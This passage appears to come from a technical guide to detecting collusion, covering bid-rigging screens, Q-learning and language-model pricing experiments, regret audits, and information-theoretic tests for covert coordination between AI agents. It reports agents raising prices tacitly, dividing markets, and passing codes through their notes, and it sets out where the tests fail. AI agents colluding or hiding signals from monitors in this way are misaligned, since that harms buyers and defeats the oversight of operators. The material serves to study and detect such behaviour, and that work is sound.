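The variance screen looks for prices that change too little. Abrantes-Metz, Froeb and colleagues (2005), in *A Variance Screen for Collusion*, developed it from a cartel that rigged bids to sell frozen perch to the US military. They compared prices before and after the cartel collapsed:

| Frozen perch, dollars per pound | During collusion | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|
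| Mean price | 3.544 | 2.970 |
| Standard deviation | 0.078 | 0.283 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.022 | 0.095 |

The mean price fell by 16 percent, while the standard deviation rose by 263 percent. The standard deviation of the cost of fresh perch rose by only 52 percent. Cartels may keep prices stable because they must coordinate again for every change, or because they hide their existence by passing on only part of each cost change.

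The screen uses the coefficient of variation, the last row of the table, and needs no cost data. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues applied it to petrol stations in Louisville, Kentucky, between 1996 and 2002. They looked for neighboring stations with high, stable prices and found none. The highest coefficient of variation in the city was only about one and a half times the lowest, whereas the perch figure more than quadrupled. They acknowledge that the result could mean the stations were competing or that the screen failed.

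One collapsed cartel is a weak basis for a general rule, and Perth is a likely exception. Its retailers earned higher margins while their prices still jumped and fell every week, so a screen for stable prices could easily have missed them. In an earlier attempt to find suspicious prices, a US Department of Justice unit spent six years in the 1970s investigating auctions with identical bids and did not uncover a single conspiracy.

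Copies of one AI model could also trigger false alarms on this screen, so the analyst would have to check how much their prices vary when they bid alone.

### Correlated bids and unequal treatment

Bajari and Ye (2003), in *Deciding Between Competition and Collusion*, test whether bids depend on anything besides costs. They assume each company knows its own cost but not its competitors'. Two conditions must then hold if the companies are competing.

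If companies are competing, their bids should meet two conditions. The first is conditional independence, which means that one company's bid should not help to predict another's after accounting for all public information about costs. The second is exchangeability, which means that a company should respond to its competitors' costs and not to their identities. Suppose companies B and C are equally close to the sites and equally busy, but company A bids $98,000 against C and $106,000 against B for similar jobs. A may have agreed not to compete hard with B.

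Bajari and Ye studied contracts for seal coating, a low-cost treatment that makes roads last longer, in Minnesota and the Dakotas between 1994 and 1998. They divided each bid by an engineer's estimate of the project's cost, then predicted this ratio from factors such as the company's distance from the site and how much of its capacity was already in use. The residual is the difference between the actual and predicted ratios. If two companies bid independently, their residuals should be uncorrelated.

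To test a correlation r over n shared auctions, they used Fisher's formula:

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) × √(n − 3)

For example, suppose two agents' residuals have a correlation of 0.35 over 60 auctions. Then z = 0.365 × 7.55 = 2.76. If the agents are independent, the probability of a correlation at least this strong in either direction is about 0.006.

A cost missing from the prediction could also produce this correlation. Suppose both agents buy fuel from the same supplier, and the analyst doesn't know the fuel price. If changes in that price account for 35 percent of the variance in each agent's residuals, and the rest is independent, the correlation will be 0.35. Adding the fuel price to the prediction should remove the correlation. If a correlation of 0.10 remained, the probability would be about 0.45.

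Bajari and Ye had this problem with the first version of their test, which found many violations. Contractors in the industry, when told of the pattern, pointed out that the test ignored how familiar each company was with a state's regulations. Bajari and Ye then added each company's share of past work in the state as a measure of familiarity. After that, only four of 23 pairs failed the independence test, so most of the earlier violations presumably reflected differences in familiarity. With a 5 percent threshold, about one pair would be expected to fail by chance.

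Only one of the four pairs had often bid in the same auctions. Its residuals had a correlation of −0.52 over 67 auctions, which gives z = −4.66. A negative correlation can also indicate collusion, since one company may bid deliberately high so that its partner's low bid wins. An analyst who looks only for bids that rise together would miss this.

Another pair failed the exchangeability test. It included the largest company in the market, whose owner had gone to prison for bid rigging in the 1980s. Bajari and Ye therefore compared competition with collusion by each of the two suspicious pairs. They asked two experienced contractors what profit margins were realistic. The collusive explanations implied much higher margins than the contractors considered plausible, so Bajari and Ye found competition almost certain.

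This conclusion depends heavily on the contractors' judgment, and contractors in an industry with a history of bid rigging may have reason to describe margins as low. Still, it shows that a highly significant correlation can be weak evidence of collusion once the analyst considers what the companies would have gained.

A cartel can also pass both tests. If all the companies calculate their competitive bids and then add 10 percent, the bids remain independent and respond to costs in the usual way. Bajari and Ye prove that if the observable costs never vary, bids from a cartel that leaves out some companies can look exactly like competitive ones. The analyst therefore needs recorded costs that vary between auctions.

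### Bids that leave money on the table

In *Robust Screens for Noncompetitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2022) test for noncompetitive bidding without needing to know the companies' costs. They found that in Japanese public-works auctions, where the lowest bid wins, surprisingly few losing bids were just above the winning one. A winner with no close competitor could have bid slightly more and still won, so a profit-maximizing company should have raised its bid.

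Suppose a company bids b and has a cost of c. Let D(b) be its chance of winning, so its expected profit is (b − c) × D(b). If b is its best bid, then for any higher bid b′:

(b − c) × D(b) ≥ (b′ − c) × D(b′)

Rearranging gives b × D(b) − b′ × D(b′) ≥ c × (D(b) − D(b′)). The right side cannot be negative, because costs are not negative and a higher bid cannot increase the chance of winning. So b × D(b) must be at least as large as b′ × D(b′), whatever the cost is. Suppose a company wins 20 percent of its auctions and would still win 19.9 percent after raising its bids by 1 percent. Then b × D(b) is 0.200b and b′ × D(b′) is about 0.201b, so the bids fail the test.

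Chassang and colleagues also test whether companies should have bid less. In the city of Tsuchiura, bidders won 22.6 percent of the time, but cutting their bids by 2 percent would have raised their win rate to 66.2 percent. For a company whose bid was 10 percent above its cost, expected profit would have more than doubled.

The two tests work better together. Low costs could explain why a company did not raise its bid, and high costs could explain why it did not lower it, but its costs cannot be both. Assuming that bids were between 2.5 and 50 percent above cost, Chassang and colleagues estimate with 95 percent confidence that at most 40 percent of the bids in Tsuchiura were competitive.

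Correlated costs and shared information don't invalidate this method, which is a major advantage over Bajari and Ye's tests. But it requires that winning one auction not affect the costs of later ones, as it would if a company ran out of capacity. The analyst must also choose the bids to test using only information the bidders had when they bid. Selecting the auctions that a company won, for example, would make its bids look far too low.

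The evidence from known cartels is encouraging. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of companies in the data, and in three of them the gap above the winning bid disappeared after the investigation began. The fourth group denied the charges and appears to have continued colluding. When Chassang and colleagues removed the winning bids and repeated the comparison with the next-lowest ones, they found no similar gap, so rounding is unlikely to explain the original pattern.

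Companies can adapt to such tests, though. Kawai and Nakabayashi followed companies after an intervention and found that a test for bid rigging no longer flagged their bids. The companies seem to have continued colluding while concealing the evidence. As with the spoofing detectors in Wang and Wellman's simulations, a test that works on past behavior may fail once bidders know about it.

### Trained screens and new markets

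Machine-learning screens combine several measures, such as the coefficient of variation and the difference between the two lowest bids. Huber and Imhof (2019) trained models on Swiss construction tenders, including some that cartels had rigged. The models correctly classified more than 80 percent of tenders they had not been trained on.

If collusion is rare, a model that classifies most tenders correctly can still be wrong about most of the ones it flags. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tenders are rigged, and a model correctly classifies 80 percent of the rigged tenders and 80 percent of the honest ones. It flags 40 rigged tenders and 190 honest ones, so only 17 percent of its flags are correct.

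Accuracy can also fall in a new market. Huber, Imhof and Ishii (2022) tested similar models on a cartel in Okinawa, Japan. Models trained and tested on Japanese tenders were right 88 to 97 percent of the time. Models trained on Swiss tenders and tested on Japanese ones, or the reverse, were substantially less accurate, partly because competitive Japanese tenders resembled rigged Swiss ones. A screen trained on human cartels could similarly mistake ordinary AI bidding for collusion.

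Another approach needs no training on past cartels. *Using Bid Rotation and Incumbency to Detect Collusion* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and colleagues, 2021) compares companies that barely won with companies that barely lost. When competing bids are almost tied, luck largely decides who wins, so the two groups should have similar amounts of unfinished work. If narrow winners consistently have less, the companies may be taking turns winning.

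In *A Study of Bid-Rigging in Procurement Auctions*, Kawai, Nakabayashi and Shimamoto applied this test in five places. In Indonesia, narrow winners had significantly less unfinished work, and the researchers estimate that at least about 3 percent of auctions there were not competitive. This minimum gives little indication of how many rigged auctions the test missed.

### What the tests need from AI bidders

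Bajari and Ye had to guess which costs the companies knew about. An operator of AI agents can often record what each agent received before it bid, including its instructions, cost estimates and search results. This record matters more than the choice of test. If two agents read the same forecast of steel prices, their bids will rise together, and the analyst can correct for that only if the record shows that both read it.

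Even a complete record of costs won't account for the matching errors of agents that run the same model. The operator can avoid this problem by giving each agent a private cost, drawn at random for every auction.

Suppose agents A and B submit sealed bids for delivery jobs. Both are given the price of fuel, and each is also given a private cost, drawn at random between $0 and $20, that the other cannot legitimately observe. A's bid should depend on the fuel price and A's own private cost. If B's private cost also helps to predict A's bid, information has passed between them. The agents' use of the same model cannot explain this, because the private costs are unrelated to anything the model has learned. The analyst can check the result with a permutation test that shuffles B's private costs among the auctions.

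This test can miss agents that collude without exchanging information about costs. For example, A and B could win on alternate days. The independence test could catch this, because one agent's bid would be unusually high whenever the other's was low. So the operator should also run that test, using the recorded costs.

The independence test also needs more auctions to detect weaker correlations. With 60 shared auctions and a 5 percent significance threshold, it detects a true correlation of 0.35 about 79 percent of the time. It needs about 190 auctions to detect a correlation of 0.20 equally often. Software agents can complete that many quickly in a test market, but if they learn from each one, the early and late bids may not be comparable.

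Chassang and colleagues' method has a different weakness with AI agents. It detects bids that fail to maximize profit, which an agent may submit simply because it is bad at bidding. A language model that rounds every bid to the nearest $1,000, for example, could leave large gaps between bids without any collusion. The operator should first test each agent against simulated competitors that cannot collude with it. If the agent's bids fail the test there too, a failure in the real market is not evidence of collusion.

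## Testing pricing algorithms that learn to collude

Managers at Perth's petrol retailers could decide to follow BP's lead. Pricing programs that learn by trial and error can reach high prices without anyone making such a decision. In simulations they often charge far more than competing sellers would, although nobody told them to and they exchange no messages. An investigator has no code or email to look for and has to find out why prices stay high. Each program may have learned that a price cut provokes its rival, or the programs may have failed to discover that a lower price pays better.

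### Learning prices by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a simple method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can meet and a column for every price it can charge. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the program corrects the entry it has just used:

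new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit this period + δ × best entry in the next row)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ is again the weight on the next period's profit. In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ was 0.95. If the old entry is 5.00, the profit is 0.30, and the best entry in the next row is 5.20, then the new entry is 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20), or about 5.04.

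In each period, the program either charges the price with the highest entry or explores by picking a price at random. At first it always explores, then it does so less and less often. In the main experiment, it explored about 14 percent of the time after 500,000 periods and 2 percent after a million.

Two such programs sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. They set prices at the same time each period, and the cheaper seller got more customers but not all of them. Competing sellers would charge about 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92. The programs could choose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each based its choice on both prices from the previous period, so its table had 225 rows and 3,375 entries.

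Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome by how far profits rose from the competitive level toward the monopoly level:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A Δ of 0 means competitive profit and 1 means full monopoly profit. In this market, each seller earns about 0.223 per period under competition and 0.338 under monopoly, so a seller that earns 0.321 has a Δ of 0.85.

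The value of Δ for the main experiment is an average over 1,000 sessions. When the researchers varied the speed of learning and the amount of exploration, Δ stayed between 0.70 and 0.90. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Unequal costs and random changes in demand also lowered it, but not to near zero.

High prices mostly disappeared when collusion would have been irrational. When δ was 0.35, which gave future profits little weight, Δ was only 0.16, and the limited choice of prices alone could account for about 0.12. Programs with no memory of past prices, and so no way to punish a price cut, also earned little more than competitive profits.

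### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices up, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single period before letting it return to its own strategy. The other program followed its learned strategy throughout.

When one program was forced to cut its price from the shared level of 1.78, the other lowered its own price by about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut brought the first program extra sales for one period but reduced its total discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average, and the cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

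A seller that is not colluding may also lower its price when a rival does, to keep its customers, so a fall in price is not necessarily punishment. Small forced cuts are more informative. After a small cut, both programs priced below that cut in the next period before returning to the old price. A system that just drifts back to its usual state would not be expected to move further away first.

The test requires control over one of the programs. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand copies of pricing algorithms and test them in simulated markets, which they could never do with human managers. An operator of AI agents already has copies of its agents. In a live market, the operator should choose at random when to force price cuts, so that news about costs cannot explain the rival's response.

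### Collusion or failed learning

In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) call high prices genuine collusion if the programs avoid price cuts because rivals would retaliate, and spurious collusion if the programs are missing a chance to earn more. They were responding to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose Q-learning programs settled on high prices even when they had no memory or valued only the current period's profit, so the threat of retaliation cannot explain those prices.

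Calvano and colleagues attribute the errors to how the programs explored. Every entry in a program's table started far too high. The program tries a price, earns less than predicted, lowers that price's entry and moves on to another price. It stops searching once the entries match what it has earned. If it tried a low price at a bad moment, it may never correct the poor score.

To check this, the researchers compared the two ways of exploring in a market where the products were identical, each unit cost 1, and customers would pay up to 2. Programs with no memory that explored at random almost always ended at a price of about 1.07, the lowest available above cost, while those with inflated starting entries stayed well above it. Programs with a one-period memory and random exploration priced competitively when δ was low and earned more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when it was high. The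 forced price cut led to punishment among these patient, high-δ programs, but not among programs whose high prices came from inflated entries.

Testing prices at the same time can cause a similar error. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, describe a result by Hansen, Misra and Pai about two identical programs with no randomness. The programs always try the same prices at the same moments, so neither learns how much it would earn by charging less than the other. Sellers that use copies of one AI model could have this problem. An operator can check by making the copies test prices at different times. If prices then fall, the copies were probably failing to learn.

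*Artificial Collusion*, a study in *Management Science*, raises a different objection, that Q-learning finds collusive strategies too slowly to matter for a firm's goals. With moderate exploration, the programs in the 2020 experiments needed about 850,000 periods to settle. At one price change every five minutes, that would take about eight years.

Calvano and colleagues point out that profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and that firms could train their programs in simulation before using them. But when they paired trained programs with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, though not quite to its old level. Their 2023 paper cites work by Frick in which a different learning method reached genuine collusion much faster. The objection is therefore strongest against basic Q-learning.

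Lambin, an economist at ESSEC Business School, argues that high prices arise because the programs learn simultaneously, and that even the apparent punishments are spurious. This argument is harder to dismiss because Q-learning programs also punish a rival for raising its price, even though the increase should benefit them. Calvano and colleagues admit that this is puzzling, but note that some textbook collusive strategies also punish any departure from the usual price.

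The best reply to Lambin is probably another check from the 2020 experiments. The researchers froze one program's learned strategy and calculated the most profitable response to it. In about half the sessions, both programs were already using their best response. On average, a program could have earned only 0.2 percent more by switching to it. So however the programs arrived at their strategies, neither could have gained much by changing its own while the other's stayed fixed. An investigator who can copy both programs should run this calculation as well as the forced price cut.

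### High prices without threats

High prices can arise without punishment, even when both sellers competently pursue their own profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a seller that commits to a "no-regret" learning program, which over many rounds earns nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against its rival's prices. A second seller then chooses its pricing to suit that program.

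The following example shows how prices can stay high. Two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one makes the sale, and the buyer will pay up to $4. In every round, the second seller draws its price at random, with a 30 percent chance of $4, 25 percent of $2 and 45 percent of $1. It never reacts to the first seller, whose best options are these:

| First seller's price | Chance of making the sale | Average revenue |
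|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 30% | $1.20 |
| $1.99 | 55% | $1.09 |
| $0.99 | 100% | $0.99 |

The first seller therefore learns to charge $3.99. The second seller makes the sale whenever it draws $2 or $1, so its average revenue is $0.95. Buyers pay about $2.15 on average, although undercutting should have pushed the price close to zero.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that if one seller uses any no-regret program and the other does at least as well as random pricing, both sellers end up with a fixed share of monopoly revenue. The share they can prove is small, but in their numerical results it is 74 percent or more.

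Forcing a price cut would reveal no punishment here. The second seller's prices don't depend on the first seller's, and one unusual round barely changes what the first seller has learned over thousands of rounds. Punishment is still good evidence of collusion, but its absence is weak evidence of competition.

The result depends on one seller committing to a learning program and the other adapting to it. In the simplest version of the market, prices became competitive when both sellers used common no-regret methods. Economists such as Harrington define collusion as a scheme of rewards and punishments, and the example doesn't meet that definition, although the buyer still pays $2.15. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues think the definition may need to expand.

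### Petrol stations and language models

The main evidence from a real market is the German petrol study by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024), in which margins in two-firm markets rose only if both firms adopted pricing software. Calvano and colleagues caution that researchers typically cannot tell from such field studies why prices rose. The programs could have learned to punish price cuts, they could have failed to explore low prices, or their designers could have built in a rule to follow rivals. Price cuts made for unrelated reasons, such as a chain's national promotion, could stand in for the cut an experimenter would force in a simulation. The analyst would check whether nearby stations with pricing software cut below the promotional price and then returned to their earlier prices.

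Language-model agents are easier to study because researchers can rerun them from any point. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each agent saw up to 100 periods of past prices and its own sales, and left notes for its next decision. The researchers told each agent to maximize long-run profit, but did not mention collusion or say that the competitor was a program. The agents could not exchange messages.

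Fish and colleagues ran each version of the instructions 21 times, and both led to prices above the competitive level within 300 periods. The version that repeated that the agent should not undermine profitability produced nearly monopoly profits. The other, which mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually sells more, produced an average profit corresponding to a Δ of about 0.55. Telling agents to prefer earlier profits, which should discourage collusion, made almost no difference to prices.

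In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the instructions that had produced the highest prices. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a Δ of about 0.43. GPT-5.2 therefore still charged more than competing sellers would, but its profits were further from the monopoly level than GPT-4's. Their 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models.

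To look for punishment, Fish and colleagues measured how each agent's price depended on the previous period's prices. With the instructions that led to higher profits, a competitor's price cut of $1 predicted a cut of about 10 cents in the next period. The response then faded by about half each period, adding up to roughly 20 cents. With the other instructions, the first response was only about 2 cents. The researchers consider these responses consistent with punishment, but they are much weaker than the reaction of the Q-learning programs. Ordinary competition could also produce responses this small. A forced price cut would be a better test and would be easy to run on these agents.

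In a different experiment, the researchers returned to an early period, replaced the plans in an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent set its price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by an average of 0.039, or about 4 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting the competitor lowered prices by a similar amount. Both changes also erased the agent's other notes, but that cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

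The result suggests that concern about price wars helped keep prices up, though only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars. A search for suspicious phrases would therefore have found little. Asking the model is not a reliable substitute either, since ChatGPT's answer was no when the researchers asked whether it would lead them into collusion.

Language-model agents can also divide a market instead of raising a shared price. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that chose how much of several goods to sell ended up dividing the goods among themselves. To detect this, an analyst has to compare which goods each agent sells, since a seller that has left the market for one good may not react to a forced price cut on it.

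Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) found that speculators in financial markets who use Q-learning programs can sustain profits above the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues note that trading programs could interact millions of times within days or even hours, so slow learning is less of an obstacle there. They also expect traders to have less power over prices than sellers of ordinary goods, although even a small effect on prices could be very profitable.

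### Auditing the gains a seller left untaken

*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that needs neither a copy of the program nor evidence of punishment. The test uses a seller's records to estimate its calibrated regret, which is how much more it could have earned by systematically replacing some of its prices with others. A seller that competes well should have low calibrated regret, and if every seller does, the market's prices approach the competitive level.

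The log must record the price the program charged in each round, how much it sold, and the probability of it choosing each possible price. Suppose a program offers its product to one potential customer per round for 1,000 rounds. In every round, it charges $6 with probability 80 percent, and $4 and $5 with probability 10 percent each. Its cost is $2.

| Price | Rounds | Sales | Estimated chance of a sale | Average profit per round |
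|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100 | 60 | 60% | $1.20 |
| $5 | 100 | 50 | 50% | $1.50 |
| $6 | 800 | 240 | 30% | $1.20 |

The auditor estimates how many sales the program would have made at a fixed price by dividing each sale at that price by the probability that the program charged it. The program charged $5 a tenth of the time, so each sale at $5 counts as ten. Its 50 sales at $5 therefore suggest that it would have made 500 if it had always charged that price.

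The auditor then looks for the best replacement for each price. Changing every $6 to $5 would have earned the seller $0.30 more in 80 percent of rounds, or $0.24 per round on average. Changing every $4 to $5 would have added another $0.03, and $5 is already the best price. The calibrated regret is $0.27 per round, so the seller fails if the auditor allows up to $0.10.

Sellers that collude through punishment should fail the test because the calculation takes the rival's past prices as given. A program that keeps its price high to avoid a price war still passes up the immediate gain from undercutting. The second seller in the earlier example would also fail, because whenever it charged $1 or $2, it could have charged $3.98 and still made the sale.

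A test should also check whether the seller could have earned more by changing one of its prices and keeping the others. In an example by Hartline and colleagues, one seller can recognize customers who won't pay much. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned the seller more, so it would pass a test that checks only single prices. But it would have earned more by changing 0.66 to 0.60 and keeping the 0.30 price.

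The seller's cost is the weakest point of the audit. If the auditor doesn't know it, the seller passes as long as some plausible cost makes its regret low. If the cost were $3.50, the seller in the table would earn the same average profit by charging $5 or $6, and its regret would be only $0.045. An auditor would flag this seller if they considered only costs between $1.50 and $2.50 plausible, but not if they also accepted $3.50.

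Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, found the same problem in a simulation. Two Q-learning sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive prices of 0.50 and 0.55. At its true cost of 0.10, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012, twice the example threshold of 0.006. At an assumed cost of 0.30, it was about 0.003, so the seller would pass the audit. These programs had no memory, so they could not have been punishing each other, and a test that forced a price cut would probably have missed them. The audit flagged them only when the auditor knew their costs fairly well.

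For a price that the seller never tried, the auditor in the 2025 paper assumes the same chance of a sale as at the next lower price the seller did try, which is the worst case for the seller. If the program in the table had never charged $5, the auditor would assume a 60 percent chance of a sale there, and the apparent gain from switching from $6 would rise from $0.30 to $0.60. Sellers therefore have a reason to try a range of prices and keep good records.

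The audit needs a great deal of data to meet its formal guarantee. With three prices up to $6, each used at least 10 percent of the time, about 185 million rounds are enough to separate a regret of $0.05 from one of $0.10 with 95 percent confidence, however demand changes from round to round. If demand is stable, 10,000 rounds like those in the table would put the $0.30 gain almost six standard errors above zero. An operator who can keep demand stable in a test market therefore needs far less data than a regulator watching a real market.

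A language-model agent doesn't normally report the probability of each price it might charge. The operator could rerun the same prompt many times and count how often each price comes up, or replace the agent's choice with a random price in a small share of rounds. Like Chassang and colleagues' bidding test, the audit can fail an agent that is merely bad at pricing. Hartline and colleagues accept this because good pricing algorithms are readily available. But it is a drawback for an operator who wants to know whether agents are colluding, so after a failed audit the operator should force a price cut before concluding that the agents respond to each other.

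### What the law requires beyond parallel prices

In the United States, sellers that charge the same high price break the law only if they agreed to do so. The Supreme Court described tacit collusion in 1993 as "not in itself unlawful", and a 2015 appeals court ruling held that it does not violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against price fixing. Courts can infer an agreement from circumstantial evidence, but that evidence must include something besides parallel prices that tends to rule out independent decisions. Hartline and colleagues quote Judge Breyer, who explained that courts could hardly order a company to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets prices.

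The Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, alleged that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. This claim relies on a channel between competitors, not just similar rents, so it would not apply to programs that learned to charge high prices from public data alone.

In a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues, Daniel Glad, a senior criminal antitrust official at the department, warned that "'The model did it' is not compliance." He said a company cannot claim to have a serious antitrust compliance program if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. His warning puts pressure on companies to test their agents, but it doesn't make independently learned high prices illegal.

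European Union law covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so authorities don't need to prove a formal deal. But the EU's Court of Justice held in its 1993 Wood Pulp judgment that parallel behavior proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation. Companies are still allowed to adapt independently to what they expect competitors to do. Showing that a program punishes a forced price cut would therefore probably not be enough under EU law either, since a program can learn to punish without any contact between the companies.

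Hartline and colleagues would change what regulators have to prove by requiring every pricing algorithm to pass their audit, whether or not anyone had communicated. San Francisco went further in 2024 and banned using algorithms to set rents. Hartline and colleagues criticize the ban for also excluding software that makes markets more competitive.

Under current law, a company investigating its own agents should keep their instructions, data sources and software contracts along with the price records. Those documents could reveal whether competitors' confidential information reached the agents, which neither the forced price cut nor the regret audit can show.

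## Measuring influence between agents and confirming it by experiment

An analyst can test sellers by forcing a price cut because the analyst already knows that they compete on price. Agents that choose suppliers, edit files or schedule jobs could signal through any of these actions, and the analyst may have no idea which. Measures from information theory don't assume a particular code. They quantify how much one agent's actions help to predict another's, but they don't explain why, so a high score is a reason to run an experiment.

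### Sixty percent agreement

Suppose agents A and B each choose between two suppliers, North and South, in every round. Over 200 rounds, each agent chooses each supplier 100 times, and both choose the same supplier in 120 rounds, or 60 percent.

| | B chooses North | B chooses South |
|---|---|---|
| A chooses North | 60 | 40 |
| A chooses South | 40 | 60 |

If the agents were unrelated, we would expect about 50 rounds in each cell. Mutual information can be calculated directly from such a table:

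I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂ [p(a,b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a,b) is the share of rounds in a cell, and p(a) and p(b) are how often each agent makes that choice. The two matching cells each have a share of 0.3 where independence predicts 0.25, and the other two have 0.2:

I = 0.6 × log₂ 1.2 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.8 ≈ 0.158 − 0.129 = 0.029 bits

B's choice has one bit of entropy, so knowing A's choice removes only about 3 percent of the uncertainty. Even so, chance is an unlikely explanation. The likelihood-ratio statistic compares how well the record fits with and without a connection between the agents. For N rounds it is:

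G = 2N × ln 2 × I ≈ 2 × 200 × 0.693 × 0.029 ≈ 8.05

Two unrelated agents would produce a value this high about 0.5 percent of the time. At a 5 percent threshold, 200 rounds are enough to detect a true agreement rate of 60 percent about four times in five. A rate of 55 percent carries only a quarter as much information, so detecting it equally often takes about 800 rounds.

That probability holds only if each agent makes a new decision every round. If each agent decides once and then keeps the same supplier for ten rounds, the record contains only 20 decisions, G falls to 0.8, and the probability rises to 0.37.

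The analyst can also estimate how much a short record inflates mutual information. If A has R options, B has C, and the record covers N rounds, the average excess is roughly (R − 1)(C − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. That is 0.004 bits for the supplier record, but with only 20 rounds it would be 0.036, more than the 0.029 the analyst is looking for. With ten options each and 200 rounds, two unrelated agents would show about 0.29 bits on average.

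Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used two standard corrections for upward bias. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts an estimate of the excess, which leaves about 0.025 bits here. Jeffreys' prior adds half a count to every cell, so combinations that happened not to occur aren't treated as impossible. Riedl also sorted the agents' guesses into two groups, high and low, to keep the tables small. A permutation test instead compares the real record with shuffled ones, which have the same upward bias.

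### A listing that both agents read

Now suppose a public web page lists one supplier first in each round, North half the time and South the other half. Each agent independently chooses the first-listed supplier 72.4 percent of the time. They agree when both follow the page or neither does, which happens with probability 0.724² + 0.276² = 0.60. The rounds divide as follows:

| | Both North | A North, B South | A South, B North | Both South |
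|---|---|---|---|---|
| North listed first | 52 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| South listed first | 8 | 20 | 20 | 52 |
| All rounds | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The bottom row is the original table, so the mutual information is still 0.029 bits and G is still 8.05, although nothing passes between the agents. Conditional mutual information removes the effect of the page by comparing the agents only within rounds that had the same listing. With Z as the listing:

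I(A;B|Z) = Σ p(a,b,z) log₂ [p(a,b|z) / (p(a|z) p(b|z))]

When North is first, two independent agents would both choose it in 0.724², or 52 percent, of rounds, which matches the table. The conditional mutual information is therefore practically zero, and the statistic falls from 8.05 to about 0.01. If B were instead copying A and ignoring the page, each listing would have 30 rounds of both North, 30 of both South and 20 of each mismatch. The conditional mutual information would still be 0.029 bits, and the probability of getting a value at least that high by chance would be about 0.02. That probability is a little higher than before because the analyst now tests two tables.

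Conditioning can also reveal a connection. Suppose B agrees with A 60 percent of the time when North is first and disagrees 60 percent of the time when South is first. Overall they agree in half the rounds, so the ordinary mutual information is zero, but the conditional version is again 0.029 bits. The analyst should calculate both measures.

If A controls the page and uses it to signal, conditioning on the listing removes the evidence, as with correcting delays for answer length. The numbers would be identical to those for a page not used for signaling, so the analyst should check Kemmerer's matrix to see which agents can change the page.

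### Copies of one model

Two agents that run the same language model, or received the same prompt, can behave as if they were both following the same unlogged instructions. For example, the model may prefer one option whenever a job is urgent, or whenever the prompt mentions that option first. An analyst cannot look up these preferences but can measure them.

For each round, the analyst reruns the model alone, perhaps 20 times, on the prompt that A received, leaving out anything that came from B, and then does the same for B's prompt, leaving out anything that came from A. If the model chooses North with probability p on A's prompt and q on B's, the agreement expected without contact is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If p and q are both 0.724 in half the rounds and both 0.276 in the rest, the expected agreement is 60 percent, and the model's shared preferences account for all of the observed agreement.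 If p and q are both 0.5 in every round, the expected agreement is 50 percent, and shared preferences don't account for the other ten points of the observed 60 percent.

Deciding whether to give a comparison copy the agent's notes is harder. The notes may contain an innocent reason for the agent's choices, such as a late delivery from South, or they may contain a code. In the covert-code markets that Denamganaï tested, the partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 sampled turns, so a comparison copy with those notes would have had the code too. Running the copies both with and without the notes, then reading the notes if the results differ, avoids having to guess.

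### Which agent reacted to which

Mutual information is the same in both directions, so it can't show which agent influences the other. An analyst could compare A's choice in one round with B's in the next, but could still mistake habit for influence. If both agents alternate between North and South, A's last choice predicts B's next one perfectly, even if neither influences the other.

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, proposed transfer entropy to address this. It measures how much A's last action helps to predict B's next one beyond what B's own past already reveals. With one round of history, it is:

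T(A→B) = Σ p(bₜ₊₁, bₜ, aₜ) log₂ [p(bₜ₊₁|bₜ, aₜ) / p(bₜ₊₁|bₜ)]

One-step transfer entropy from agent A to agent B is the conditional mutual information between A's last action and B's next one, given B's last one. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) describes it as a nonlinear version of Granger causality, an older test of whether one series helps forecast another.

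If B's choice matches A's previous one 60 percent of the time and the choices are otherwise random, T(A→B) is 0.029 bits and T(B→A) is zero. Both are zero for the alternating agents. Schreiber found the same in a simulated chain of linked variables. When neighbors settled into a two-step cycle, they were exchanging no information. Their mutual information was still 1 bit, but the transfer entropy was zero.

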